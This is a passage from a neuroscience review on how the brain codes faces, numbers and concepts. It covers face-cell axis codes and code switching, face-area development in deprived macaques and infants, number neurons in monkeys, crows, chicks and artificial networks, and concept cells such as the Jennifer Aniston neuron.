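Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on the study, called the idea of one cell per face a straw man that researchers in the field had never taken seriously. They also objected that the study did not establish what would have made the decoding fail, and asked whether a space built from pictures of round fruit would have worked as well. They added that monkeys need hundreds of training trials to tell individual monkeys apart by their faces, and that destroying the part of the cortex that contains most of the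 face patches does little harm to this ability. Their objection to the decoding is reasonable, but it does not affect the test with designed faces, where a specific prediction of the axis code could have been wrong. The evidence from brain damage is harder to answer, because it suggests that monkeys may not depend on these patches to recognise individuals, even if the patches affect how faces look to them.

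### Face cells and other objects

Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) note that face neurons also respond to fruit, clocks and single eyes, though less than to faces. These weak responses could be noise, or they could show what the neurons are tuned to.

Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, analysed how cells in and around the face patches of macaques responded to hundreds of objects. The differences between a face cell's responses to non-face objects, such as a kettle and a shoe, predicted how strongly the cell preferred faces. This would not be expected if the cell detected only features unique to faces. Features from artificial networks trained to recognise objects in general accounted for the relationship, but colour and simple shape did not. They concluded that a face cell is tuned to an axis in a space of all objects, and that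 faces happen to lie near one end of it.

A face cell can also fire when there is no face. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports recordings from two macaques looking at natural scenes. Their face cells responded to the part of a picture where a face would be expected, given the position of the body, even if something else was there.

However, face cells do not simply follow how face-like an image looks to people. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* compared ten pictures of objects containing an illusory face with ten ordinary pictures. People had rated both sets at about 3 out of 10 for how easily they could see a face, yet face cells responded more to the illusory faces. "Face cell" is therefore a convenient name based on what drives a neuron most strongly, but it may be a poor description of what the neuron's activity represents.

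### Codes that change within a fraction of a second

Under the axis code, each neuron keeps the same axis. She, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, found that this is not true for familiar faces. They showed macaques pictures and videos of monkeys every day for at least a month, then recorded neural responses in the anterior patch, a patch in the perirhinal cortex (a region important for visual memory) and a patch at the tip of the temporal lobe. The test set mixed 36 familiar monkey faces with 1,000 unfamiliar ones.

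At first, a neuron in the anterior or perirhinal patch had the same axis for familiar and unfamiliar faces. After about 105 milliseconds in the anterior patch, and somewhat later in the perirhinal patch, its axes for the two kinds of face began to point in different directions. A decoder trained on late responses to unfamiliar faces then did badly on familiar ones. The change altered which faces a neuron responded to most, so it was more than a general rise or fall in firing. In the example, neuron A might start with weights of 4 and 2 for all faces, then switch to 1 and −3 for familiar ones. The effect was much weaker at the tip of the temporal lobe.

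In a study by She and colleagues, axes in the continuous face space explained responses to familiar and unfamiliar faces equally well. This suggests that memory does not replace that space with a separate stable pattern for each known individual, which would be closer to a set of symbols. The same neurons seem to carry information about what the animal sees and, slightly later, about whether it has seen that face before.

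A larger change happens with any face. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) recorded from the middle and anterior patches of three macaques. They described pictures of faces and 1,392 other objects with 60 features taken from an artificial network, then worked out each neuron's axis separately from its responses to objects and its responses to faces. A neuron with a single fixed axis should give the same result in both cases.

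Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the axes for faces and for other objects roughly agreed. Both pointed towards the part of the object space where faces lie, so a neuron fired more for anything with face-like features, which is useful for detecting a face. Around 100 milliseconds, the axis for faces changed in less than 20 milliseconds. In 62% of neurons in the middle patch, it reversed along the main dimensions of the object space, and the neurons also became sensitive to finer differences between faces. A cell that had fired more for rounder faces might now fire more for less round ones and start to respond to the distance between the eyes. The axis for other objects stayed the same throughout.

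The reversal makes sense if the neurons have to both detect faces and tell them apart, because features that all faces share are good for detection but useless for telling one face from another. Shi and colleagues reconstructed faces from the early and late responses separately. The early responses worked better with few neurons, because they captured the largest differences between faces, but the late responses identified faces more accurately with many neurons. A decoder trained on one period failed completely on the other.

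The switch also depends on more than how strongly a picture excites the neurons. Some pictures of bodies with the heads hidden excited them more than some faces did but caused no switch, while some degraded faces excited them weakly and still caused one. The anterior patch switched later than the middle patch, so feedback from it could not have caused the middle patch's switch. Shi and colleagues suspect that connections within each patch cause the switch, although Tsao told The Transmitter that the team lacks "clinching evidence".

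These results may reconcile the two views of face cells. Vinken and colleagues did not look at how tuning changes over time, and averaging over the whole response mixes a general code with a specialised one. But the switch itself is more certain than its interpretation as a step from detecting a face to identifying it. Johannes Fahrenfort, a psychologist at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, told The Transmitter that the switch could instead reflect a change in how the brain organises what it sees or in conscious experience.

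These results are evidence both for and against symbols. A single neuron's firing rate means one thing at 90 milliseconds and another at 130, so it cannot be a reusable unit with a fixed meaning. But this switch occurs for faces and not for objects, so it depends on a category, though one without a sharp boundary. Shi and colleagues found robust switches for human and monkey faces, variable ones for dog faces and weaker ones for illusory faces. Artificial networks whose units keep fixed axes do not capture the switch, which limits their use as models of the brain.

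### One code for seeing and imagining

If the brain represents a seen object by its position in a feature space, it might use the same position to imagine that object. Wadia, Reed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects in human ventral temporal cortex* by recording from single neurons in patients with epilepsy, in the brain region that includes the fusiform face area. About 80% of the neurons that responded to pictures used an axis code for objects. When the patients imagined objects, about 40% of these axis-coding neurons became active in a way that matched their responses to the pictures.

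This adds another possibility to the imagery debate, because a point in a feature space is an analogue without being a map-like image. It is an analogue rather than a symbolic description because similar objects have nearby points, but distance in the space reflects how much objects differ rather than how far apart they are in the scene. The finding shows that at least some imagery reuses the analogue code of perception, though fewer than half of the axis-coding neurons took part, and it does not rule out map-like images in other areas.

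### Monkeys that had never seen a face

None of these recordings show whether face areas are inborn, because the animals and people had seen faces all their lives. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, monkeys do not have face areas at birth. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* reports repeated scans of four infant macaques that lived with their mothers and other monkeys. Two were scanned extensively from the age of ten days to more than two years. Selective responses to faces developed gradually over the first year.

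That timing fits both learning and an inborn plan that takes months to unfold, much as adult teeth come in long after birth. To separate the two explanations, Arcaro and colleagues (2017) raised three macaques from birth without letting them see faces. The monkeys' caretakers wore masks but left their hands and bodies visible, and room dividers hid the other monkeys in the colony, though the infants could still hear and smell them.

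After a year, fMRI showed no face areas in these monkeys. Areas for hands, bodies and scenes had formed in their usual places, so the deprivation had not damaged the visual cortex in general. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that when the monkeys later saw faces, their face areas never became as strong as those of normally raised animals. This might be because the areas can form only during a limited period, or because the monkeys had developed different habits of looking.

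The experiment is strong evidence that a macaque needs to see faces to have a normal face area. Only three monkeys were deprived of faces, but all three lacked an area that normally raised macaques reliably have. It is less clear whether seeing faces creates the selectivity or preserves an inborn selectivity that fades without use. Fading is less likely because normal newborn monkeys don't have face areas.

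Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every image containing a face from an artificial network's training set, yet the network still developed units that preferred faces. These units were less specialised than those in a network also trained on faces, but the network showed no significant loss in its ability to categorise faces or tell them apart. General experience with objects can therefore produce some preference for faces, which fits Vinken's view that face cells have axes in a general object space. Such experience evidently did not produce face areas in the monkeys, perhaps because the neurons that preferred faces were too scattered to form a patch that fMRI can detect.

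### Face areas in young infants

Researchers can't raise children without faces to test whether face areas are inborn, so they try to scan infants as early as possible. The scans are difficult because the infants have to be awake and still. *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants* reported usable scans from nine of the 17 infants tested, who were three to eight months old. Eight of the nine had regions that responded more strongly to faces or to scenes, arranged much as in adults. But a region that responds more to faces than to scenes isn't necessarily specific to faces, because it might respond just as strongly to toys.

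*Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* (Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) reports a stricter test. The researchers combined two sets of scans from 65 infants, who watched films of children's faces, hands and feet, toys and landscapes. A region counted as face-selective only if it responded more to faces than to each of the other three categories. The researchers chose the most face-responsive voxels using part of an infant's data and measured their responses in the rest, so that chance fluctuations in the first part could not create the result. Only 33 infants had enough data for this analysis.

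In the full group of infants, four regions passed the test: the fusiform face area, the occipital face area (which responds to parts of faces), and two regions involved in social understanding. In the younger half, aged about two to five months, the fusiform face area passed but the occipital face area did not. Kosakowski and colleagues also describe both social regions as selective in the younger infants, but in the medial prefrontal one, the difference between responses to faces and toys fell just short of statistical significance.

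This order is surprising if the brain learns faces in stages, from parts to wholes, because the area for parts should then mature first. The study didn't detect selectivity in the occipital face area, but the group was small, so it could have missed it.

Scalp recordings of electrical activity suggest that face selectivity begins later. In *The emergence of visual category representations in infants’ brains*, infants watched a rapid stream of images in which one category recurred 0.857 times a second. If the brain distinguishes that category from the others, its activity should contain a rhythm at the same rate. This response to faces was absent in 17 infants aged three to four months and appeared after four months. The studies do not necessarily conflict, because scalp electrodes may miss small or deep areas and Kosakowski's infants saw moving faces for much longer. But it remains uncertain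 when face selectivity begins.

Even the earliest of these ages comes after two months of looking at faces, which make up an unusually large share of what young infants see. For evidence from closer to birth, *Connectivity at the origins of domain specificity in the cortical face and place networks* (Kamps, Hendrix and colleagues, 2020) examined connections between brain regions in newborns with an average age of 27 days. Activity already rose and fell together across the regions where face areas later appear, and likewise across those where scene areas later appear. The future face areas had closer links to the part of V1 that represents the centre of gaze, and the future scene areas to the parts that represent the edges of the visual field. These scans show a pattern of connections, but they do not show that any of the areas responded to faces.

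### Other categories at two months

In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) asked whether early organisation extends beyond faces. They left faces out and showed infants three pictures of each of 12 kinds of thing, including cats, crabs, trees, towels and shopping trolleys. They obtained usable scans from 101 infants at about two months, 44 at nine months and 17 adults.

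Researchers measured how similar the patterns of brain activity were for each pair of pictures. A region groups pictures by category if, for example, two cats produce more similar patterns than a cat and a towel. Because cats might also share a colour or outline, the researchers subtracted the effects of size, colour, elongation and compactness. After this correction, high-level areas on the underside of the brain grouped pictures by category even in two-month-old infants. These areas also separated animals from inanimate things, though much less clearly than at later ages. The correlation with a perfect division between the two was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

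The lateral occipital cortex, which comes earlier in the pathway, showed no such grouping in infants. So the brain does not appear to finish developing each stage before starting the next, which is consistent with Kosakowski and colleagues' findings on faces. However, the signals were weak, and the results depend on averages across many infants. The researchers also found no sign that an infant's patterns at nine months resembled its own at two months more than they resembled other infants' patterns.

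An artificial network trained on images matched the infants' brain activity better than the same network before training. This shows that a brain could learn such features from experience, but not that the infants had done so. Two-month-olds have blurred vision and have probably seen few examples of categories such as crabs, so they are unlikely to have learned each category separately. O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether the brain learns this organisation quickly or has it from birth, and suggest that an inborn tendency to separate categories may combine with learning.

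### Inborn face areas or an inborn coarse map

Two accounts fit much of this evidence. In the first, genes set aside part of the cortex for faces, and its neurons respond more strongly to faces as soon as they are mature enough to respond to anything complex. Experience refines this selectivity and keeps it from fading. The fusiform face area becomes selective early, and at about the same age as regions for social understanding. Both findings support this account.

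In the other account, genes and spontaneous activity provide only a coarse map, which includes gradients such as centre versus edge of gaze and a plan of long-distance connections. Infants look straight at faces, so faces repeatedly activate the part of the map that represents the centre of gaze, and the neurons there become selective for them. Scenes fill the whole view and shape a different part. People develop a face area in the same place because they start with the same map and look at faces in the same way. *Rethinking Innateness* described this kind of development.

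The face-deprived macaques favour the coarse map over a ready-made face area, and the connections in newborns are what we would expect from such a map. Early selectivity in infants is at most weak evidence against it, because two months may be enough time to learn. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* found areas selective for scenes in infants of two to nine months, before they could move around by themselves. Scene areas therefore do not depend on experience of navigating, but they may still depend on visual experience, because the infants had spent months looking at rooms. The evidence on face areas is less decisive for humans than for macaques, because no study has separated a child's age from the amount of time spent seeing faces.

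Premature birth could help to separate the effects of maturation and visual experience. An infant born eight weeks early has eight more weeks of visual experience than a full-term infant conceived on the same day. If face selectivity depends on maturation, both should develop it at the same age since conception, but if it depends on seeing faces, the premature infant should develop it earlier. O'Doherty's group scanned 130 two-month-olds, 29 of them premature, and plans to compare the premature infants with the others. Selective responses to faces in scans from the first days of life would support an inborn face area, although their absence could simply mean that the cortex was still immature.

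Scanning face-deprived monkeys every few weeks from birth could show whether face selectivity appears briefly and then fades, as it should if face areas are inborn, or never appears. Electrodes could show what neurons encode in the place where the face area would normally be. If experience fills in a coarse map, these neurons should have ordinary axes in the general object space. When the monkeys first see a face, the neurons should respond with that general code and not switch, 100 milliseconds later, to a code for telling faces apart.

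## Number neurons: quantities and numerals

Every scene contains some number of objects, so researchers can't raise a monkey without exposure to number, as they can without exposure to faces. Number is useful in the dispute over symbols because people represent the same content in two formats, as quantities such as four dots and as numerals such as "4".

A number neuron fires most for a particular number of items, called its preferred number. A neuron that prefers four fires most for four dots, less for three or five, and even less for two or six. To check that these neurons respond to number rather than some other feature, researchers vary the size and position of the dots, and in some displays keep their total area or density the same for every number. In monkeys, many of these neurons are in the ventral intraparietal area, a part of the parietal cortex that encodes number across different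 senses, according to *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex* (2026).

### An analogue code for quantity

The larger a neuron's preferred number, the wider the range of numbers it responds to. *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium* (2026) notes that a logarithmic scale describes these responses best in both primates and birds. On such a scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so 1 is as far from 2 as 4 is from 8.

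Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second for its preferred number, p, and 10 fewer times a second for each doubling or halving. Its rate for n dots is

20 − 10 × |log₂(n/p)|,

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Three neurons of this kind would respond as follows:

| Dots shown | Neuron preferring 2 | Neuron preferring 4 | Neuron preferring 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
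| 4 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 8 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 9 | 0 | 8.3 | 18.3 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The neuron preferring 2 fires at half its maximum rate or more for 1 to 4 dots, and the neuron preferring 8 does so for 4 to 16 dots. Going from one dot to two changes the rates of two neurons by 10 each, but going from eight to nine changes the rates of two neurons by only 1.7 each. Firing rates vary from moment to moment, so a brain that relied on these neurons would often confuse eight with nine but rarely one with two.

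People and animals both confuse numbers that are close together more often than numbers that are far apart and, when the difference is the same, large numbers more often than small ones. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* describes both effects in the behaviour and neurons of humans, monkeys and crows.

The code is an analogue because nearby numbers produce similar population activity. It is also distributed, since each neuron responds to several numbers and the brain needs many neurons to cover the range.

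Other neurons represent number more simply. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found neurons with no preferred number, whose activity rose or fell steadily as the number of dots increased from 2 to 32. This is also an analogue code, like that of the neuron whose firing rises with the angle of the elbow. Roitman and colleagues suggest that these neurons provide the input to neurons with preferred numbers.

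A single logarithmic scale may not cover all numbers. In a study announced by the University of Bonn (2023), people judged whether a number of dots was odd or even. They usually answered correctly without hesitation for fewer than five dots, but beyond that their errors and response times rose steadily. The patterns of activity for small and large numbers also formed separate groups. However, *Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges* (Cai, Hofstetter and colleagues, 2021) reports that fMRI showed small and large numbers within the same maps in the cortex, with no break between them.

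It is less certain how much the brain depends on any one group of number neurons. *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* reports that silencing this part of the parietal cortex with a drug made monkeys worse at comparing numbers of dots, but also at a colour task. The region seems to contribute to judging number without being specialised for it.

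### Number neurons without number training

Researchers first found number neurons in monkeys after long training in judging number, so the training might have created them. Viswanathan and Nieder (2013), in *Neuronal correlates of a visual “sense of number”*, tested this with two monkeys that had learned only to match colours. The monkeys saw one to five coloured dots and, a second later, another set of dots. They had to release a bar if the colour was the same.

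In the ventral intraparietal area, 13% of 238 neurons responded to the number of dots, as did 14% of 268 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. About as many neurons responded to colour, which the monkeys needed for their task. In monkeys trained to judge number, the share of neurons that respond to number is about the same in the parietal area but roughly twice as large in the prefrontal cortex. Training therefore seems to recruit more prefrontal neurons to a code that already exists.

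In *Neurons in the Endbrain of Numerically Naive Crows Spontaneously Encode Visual Numerosity*, Wagener, Loconsole and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with two crows. They recorded 403 neurons in a forebrain area with a role similar to that of the prefrontal cortex, and 12% responded most strongly to a particular number. In crows trained on number the share was 20%, but the neurons were no more sharply tuned. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago, and birds have no layered cortex, so Wagener and colleagues conclude that the two groups evolved the same code independently.

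"Untrained" here means only that nobody had taught the animals to judge number. The crows were two and six years old, and all the animals had seen groups of objects since early life. Viswanathan and Nieder suggest that number neurons probably develop from this ordinary visual experience.

The colour task might also have taught the animals something about number. The second set of dots matched the first in both colour and number or in neither, so an animal could have used either feature. When the researchers tested for this by showing only black dots, both species did no better than chance, so the animals had not learned to choose by number. Their neurons might still have come to track a feature that correlated with reward.

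Young chicks have had less time to learn than adult animals, but Kobylkov, Mayer and colleagues (2022), in *Number neurons in the nidopallium of young domestic chicks*, found that their number neurons were much like those of adults and suggested that they might be inborn. Lorenzi, Perrino and colleagues (2024), in *Innate responses to numerousness reveal neural activation in different brain regions*, tested newly hatched chicks that had never seen anything. The chicks distinguished displays of flashing dots by number when one had three times as many dots as the other, even though the size and spacing of the dots kept changing. Several brain regions, including the one with number neurons, responded differently depending on whether the number changed. But the researchers measured the activity of a gene that switches on in recently active cells, and this method cannot show whether individual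 neurons preferred particular numbers.

*Prenatal light exposure affects number sense and the mental number line* (2025) reports that light before hatching influences how chicks deal with number. A chick can't see groups of objects to compare through its shell, so the light's influence is probably permissive rather than instructive. The chick experiments are good evidence that some sense of number comes before visual experience, but nobody has yet shown this for the tuning of single neurons.

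### How neurons represent numerals

Diester and Nieder (2007) spent months teaching two monkeys what the numerals 1 to 4 stand for (*Semantic Associations between Signs and Numerical Categories in the Prefrontal Cortex*). The monkeys saw either a numeral or a set of dots, waited a second, and judged whether a new set of dots matched it in number. They were right 88% of the time with numerals and 87% with dots.

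In the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, 157 of 692 neurons (23%) were "association neurons", which responded in similar ways to numerals and to the matching numbers of dots. One fired most for both two dots and the numeral "2". Association neurons also fired more for numerals close in value to the preferred one than for distant numerals, so they were responding to what the numerals meant, not just to their shape. When the monkeys misjudged a numeral, these neurons' responses to numerals and dots matched less closely, which links the neurons to behaviour. In the parietal cortex, only 8 of 437 neurons were association neurons.

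In humans, the neurons that respond to quantities and those that respond to numerals overlap less. *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers* (Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues, 2018) reports recordings from 585 neurons in the medial temporal lobes of nine patients doing simple sums with dots or digits from 1 to 5. About 16% of the neurons responded to the number of dots and 3% to the value of digits. Only six neurons responded to both, and four of those responded most strongly to the same number in both formats.

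In *Single-neuron representation of nonsymbolic and symbolic number zero*, Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues (2024) analysed a larger set of recordings, in which 17 patients judged whether numbers from 0 to 9 were odd or even. Of 801 neurons, 121 responded to the number of dots, 15 to digits and five to both. Chance alone would produce about two neurons that responded to both, and five was not statistically significantly more than that. Only two of the five preferred the same number in both formats.

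| Where researchers recorded | Neurons | Neurons that linked numerals to quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey prefrontal cortex | 692 | 157 with similar responses to both |
| Monkey parietal cortex | 437 | 8 with similar responses to both |
| Human medial temporal lobe, 2018 | 585 | 4 with the same preferred number |
| Human medial temporal lobe, 2024 | 801 | 2 with the same preferred number |

The difference between species may be a difference between brain regions, because nobody recorded from the patients' prefrontal cortex. The tasks also differed, since the monkeys had to compare each numeral directly with a set of dots, while the patients could treat digits as a separate system.

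Brain imaging gives mixed evidence about other regions. In *Nonsymbolic Numerosity Maps at the Occipitotemporal Cortex Respond to Symbolic Numbers* (2023), only one of several maps that respond to the number of dots also responded to numerals. But the 2024 study of zero cites recordings of the brain's magnetic fields in which an empty display and the digit "0" produced similar activity. With either method, separate groups of cells close together could look like a shared code.

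The two codes also differ in sharpness. In Diester and Nieder's monkeys, the response of association neurons fell by 50% between the preferred numeral and the next best one, compared with 40% for dots. The contrast was clearer in the 2018 human recordings, where neurons that preferred one digit responded much less to all the others, and only slightly more to neighbouring digits than to distant ones. A decoder's errors for dots were usually close to the correct number, while its errors for digits hardly depended on distance. The decoder was also less accurate for digits (39%, compared with 66% for dots and 20% for guessing), but this may be because it used only 16 digit neurons, compared with 92 dot neurons.

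Zero shows the same contrast. Neurons that preferred an empty display fired more for one dot than for two, so they encoded "no dots" as the smallest quantity, not simply as the absence of a picture. Even so, the population's activity for an empty display was clearly separate from its activity for one to four dots. Activity for the digit "0" was not set apart from activity for the other digits in this way.

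The digit code therefore meets two of the tests for symbols fairly well. It is invariant, because the neurons responded to a digit in different fonts, and it is nearly categorical. The evidence that it can be recombined is weaker. A reusable symbol for 3 should be active whether 3 is the first or the second number in a sum. Among the neurons that responded to dots as the first number, 22 also responded to dots as the second, and nine of these preferred the same number both times, more than expected by chance. For digits, the share of neurons that responded to the second number was no higher than chance. But with so few digit neurons, the study could easily have missed a reusable code.

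The patients' brains did represent the operation separately. About 2% of neurons responded differently to addition and subtraction, whether the instruction was a word or a sign. A neuron that responds to addition whatever the two numbers are resembles an operation on variables, but the study did not show how such neurons interact with neurons that represent numbers.

### Number units in artificial networks

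Simulations have weakened the argument, based on the findings in untrained animals, that genes specify number neurons. In 2019, Nasr and colleagues reported that an artificial network trained only to recognise objects contained units with preferred numbers. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder (2021) found units for zero in such a network, and removing them specifically impaired its judgement of zero.

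Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, then asked whether the network needed any training. They took AlexNet, an object-recognition network, and randomly shuffled the connection strengths within each layer, which destroyed what it had learned about objects. When they showed it 1 to 30 dots, some units still had preferred numbers. Kim and colleagues published a fuller study in 2021.

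*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* summarises the explanation shared by both lines of work, that number units can arise by adding together units whose activity rises with number and units whose activity falls. Suppose that, for one to five dots, a rising unit gives 0, 4, 6, 7 and 7, and a falling unit gives 7, 7, 6, 4 and 0. Their sum is 7, 11, 12, 11 and 7, which peaks at three dots. If the rising unit is given three times the weight, the sum is 7, 19, 24, 25 and 21, which peaks at four. Random connections will produce many such combinations. The rising units resemble the neurons that Roitman and colleagues found in monkeys.

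If this is right, number neurons could be hardwired and present at birth without any gene having evolved to produce them. Genes would only need to specify a layered network whose neurons combine many inputs, not a representation of number. Learning could then make the code more precise. In *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines* (2019), networks trained on unlabelled images got better at distinguishing numbers during training, as children do with age.

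*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) challenged the simulations. It repeated the analysis and found number units in 9.6% of the trained network and 12.8% of an untrained one. But as the researchers tested the units on more images, these shares shrank until too few units remained to draw response curves. They concluded that the original result came from a flawed analysis, not from a sense of number.

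One possible reason for the decline is that such tests accept a unit only if number affects it and the layout of the dots does not. A small sample can easily miss a weak effect of layout, so units that respond to both may pass as pure number units. The recordings from monkeys and crows rely on a similar test. In those recordings, 12% to 14% of neurons passed, compared with about 1% that passed by chance when the researchers shuffled the data. Number therefore affects most of the cells that passed, but some may also respond weakly to layout. Similarly, the judgements that people and networks make about displays depend mainly on number, but also on features such as area.

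An untrained network is also a poor model of a newborn brain. Shuffling AlexNet's trained weights preserves their overall distribution, and engineers designed the network's architecture to recognise objects. The simulations therefore show that number units can arise without being specified, but not that they arise this way in animals.

fMRI found no face areas in the macaques raised without seeing faces, although *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* describes units that prefer faces in networks with random connections. So we evidently cannot tell from a random network which of its accidental preferences a brain will develop into a working system.

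## Concept cells in the human medial temporal lobe

The strongest candidates for symbols recorded so far in the human brain are concept cells, which fire for a particular person, place or thing in very different pictures, and sometimes for the name alone. They are in the medial temporal lobe, where Kutter and colleagues also found neurons for single digits. This region lies deep on each side of the brain and includes the hippocampus, the amygdala and the entorhinal cortex. It receives signals from the areas that process faces and objects, and it is essential for forming lasting memories.

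Scientists proposed such cells long before anyone found them. In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski extended Hubel and Wiesel's account of edge detectors, reasoning that combining signals over further steps could produce "gnostic neurons", each representing a whole face or object. Two years later Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT about a fictional surgeon who removed all of a patient's several thousand neurons for "mother" and then turned to the neurons for "grandmother". The story gave the grandmother cell its name. In 1972 Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception, in which a small number of highly informative neurons represent whatever a person is looking at. All three assumed that at least several neurons represent each concept, so losing one neuron would not erase the concept.

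### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded single neurons in eight patients with epilepsy. Each patient first looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers quickly identified the pictures that had caused a response, then showed the patient three to eight different views of what each of those pictures showed.

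The researchers recorded 993 units. A unit is either one neuron or a few neighbouring neurons whose signals cannot be separated. Of these units, 132 responded to at least one picture, meaning that their firing rose more than five standard deviations above its usual level. On average, a responsive unit responded to only 2.8% of the pictures.

One neuron in the hippocampus fired for all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, but hardly at all for the other 80 pictures, including some of her with the actor Brad Pitt. It fired about five times within 0.6 seconds of her picture appearing and was otherwise almost silent. A neuron in another patient fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in a Catwoman costume and the written words "Halle Berry", but not for other people dressed as Catwoman. The images that made this neuron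 fire have no simple visual feature in common.

To measure invariance, the researchers calculated how often a unit fired more for a random picture of its preferred subject than for a random picture of anything else. A unit that always did so would score 1, and one that responded equally to both would score 0.5. By this measure, 51 of the 132 responsive units were invariant, with a median score of 0.94. The preferred subject was a person for 38 of these units, a landmark for six, an animal for five and food for two. Only eight of the 132 responsive units responded to the written name of their preferred subject.

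In one patient, a unit fired for the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera", and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. The unit's activity therefore matched what the patient took the building to be, even when the patient was wrong. This makes the activity a good candidate for representation in the strict sense, which requires that a representation can be mistaken.

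A later study from the same group, *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009), added names spoken by a computer. One neuron fired for three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and more weakly for the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Rey, Gori and colleagues then showed patients three pictures of each person, repeating each picture 30 times. They could not tell from a neuron's firing which of the three pictures the patient was looking at. Neurons in the face areas, by contrast, change their firing gradually as facial features change.

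### Firing and conscious recognition

Concept cells also respond differently to the same picture depending on whether the patient recognises it. In *Human single-neuron responses at the threshold of conscious recognition*, Quian Quiroga, Mukamel and colleagues (2008) showed patients pictures for between 33 and 264 milliseconds, then covered them with a masking image. Patients recognised 47% of the pictures at the shortest duration and 96% at the longest. One neuron responded most strongly to the World Trade Center. Its picture appeared eight times, for 66 milliseconds each time, and the patient recognised it three times. The neuron fired five to eight pulses each time the patient recognised the picture and none the other five times.

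The researchers found 29 cases in which a patient recognised a picture on four presentations and missed it on four others of the same length. The neurons responded much more strongly when the patient recognised the picture.

Later evidence suggests that the response is not always all-or-none. Reber, Faber and colleagues (2017), in *Single-Neuron Correlates of Conscious Perception in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, asked patients to look for two target pictures in a rapid stream. People often miss the second target if it comes soon after the first. The researchers studied 79 neurons whose preferred target the patient had sometimes missed. Some fired only when the patient saw the target, but others also fired when the patient missed it, usually later and more weakly. In every part of the medial temporal lobe, firing carried information about whether the preferred picture had appeared, even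 when the patient reported not seeing it. Reber and colleagues suggest that the mask in the earlier experiment may have stopped the signal before it reached the medial temporal lobe. If so, these neurons can respond to a picture that the person is not aware of, but awareness makes the response stronger and better timed.

### How many cells serve a concept

Nobody can record every neuron in the region, but the fact that researchers find concept cells at all in a short session shows that each concept must have many. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), analysed 34 sessions with an average of 42 units and 88 pictures. The region has about a billion neurons. If exactly one of them stood for each subject, the chance of recording the right neuron for any of the 88 pictures would be about

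42 × 88 / 1,000,000,000,

or one in 270,000 sessions. In fact, about 16 of the 88 pictures in each session made at least one unit respond. If k neurons respond to a picture, the chance that the 42 units include one of them is roughly 42k / 1,000,000,000. For this to equal 16/88, k must be about 4.3 million.

Those millions of neurons could still form a local code if they were duplicates that all stood for the same thing. To rule this out, researchers need to know how many things each neuron responds to. Waydo and colleagues defined a as the share of all familiar items that make a neuron fire, and began by treating every value of a as equally likely. If a neuron then responds to s out of S pictures, the probability of each value of a is proportional to

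aˢ × (1 − a)ˢ′, where s′ = S − s,

and the average estimate is (s + 1) / (S + 2). A neuron that responds to one picture in 100 gets an estimate of 2/102, or about 2%, and one that responds to none gets about 1%. With so few pictures, one neuron's record gives little information about the true value of a.

Waydo and colleagues got a narrower estimate by analysing all the units in a session together and averaging across sessions. They concluded that a probably lies between 0.2% and 1%, though the result depends on how strong a response has to be to count. The next table shows what three of their values would mean for a person who recognises 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object.

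| Share of items that activate a neuron | Neurons active for one item | Items that activate one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23% (most likely value, strict threshold) | 2.3 million | 23 to 69 |
| 0.54% (average, strict threshold) | 5.4 million | 54 to 162 |
| 1.2% (average, looser threshold) | 12 million | 120 to 360 |

The estimate assumes that all neurons have the same value of a, which is probably wrong. If a were 0.54% for every unit, each would have a 38% chance of responding to at least one of 88 pictures, so about 16 of the 42 units in a session should respond. Only about eight did, although they responded to nearly as many pictures as predicted. Some neurons therefore seem to respond to more items than average, and others seem to respond to fewer or have a different function.

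Other biases could make the true share smaller. Most neurons near an electrode stay silent throughout a session, so researchers never detect them. Researchers also choose pictures of people and places that the patient knows well, which may activate more neurons than unfamiliar things do. But if half of the unresponsive neurons have nothing to do with recognising objects, the average rises from 0.54% to 0.9%.

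Waydo and colleagues also consider that the neurons might represent only a few hundred recent or familiar things, instead of everything the person can recognise. A neuron that responded to 0.54% of 300 things would respond to one or two of them. That would be close to a local code, although each thing would still activate millions of neurons.

### Tests of context

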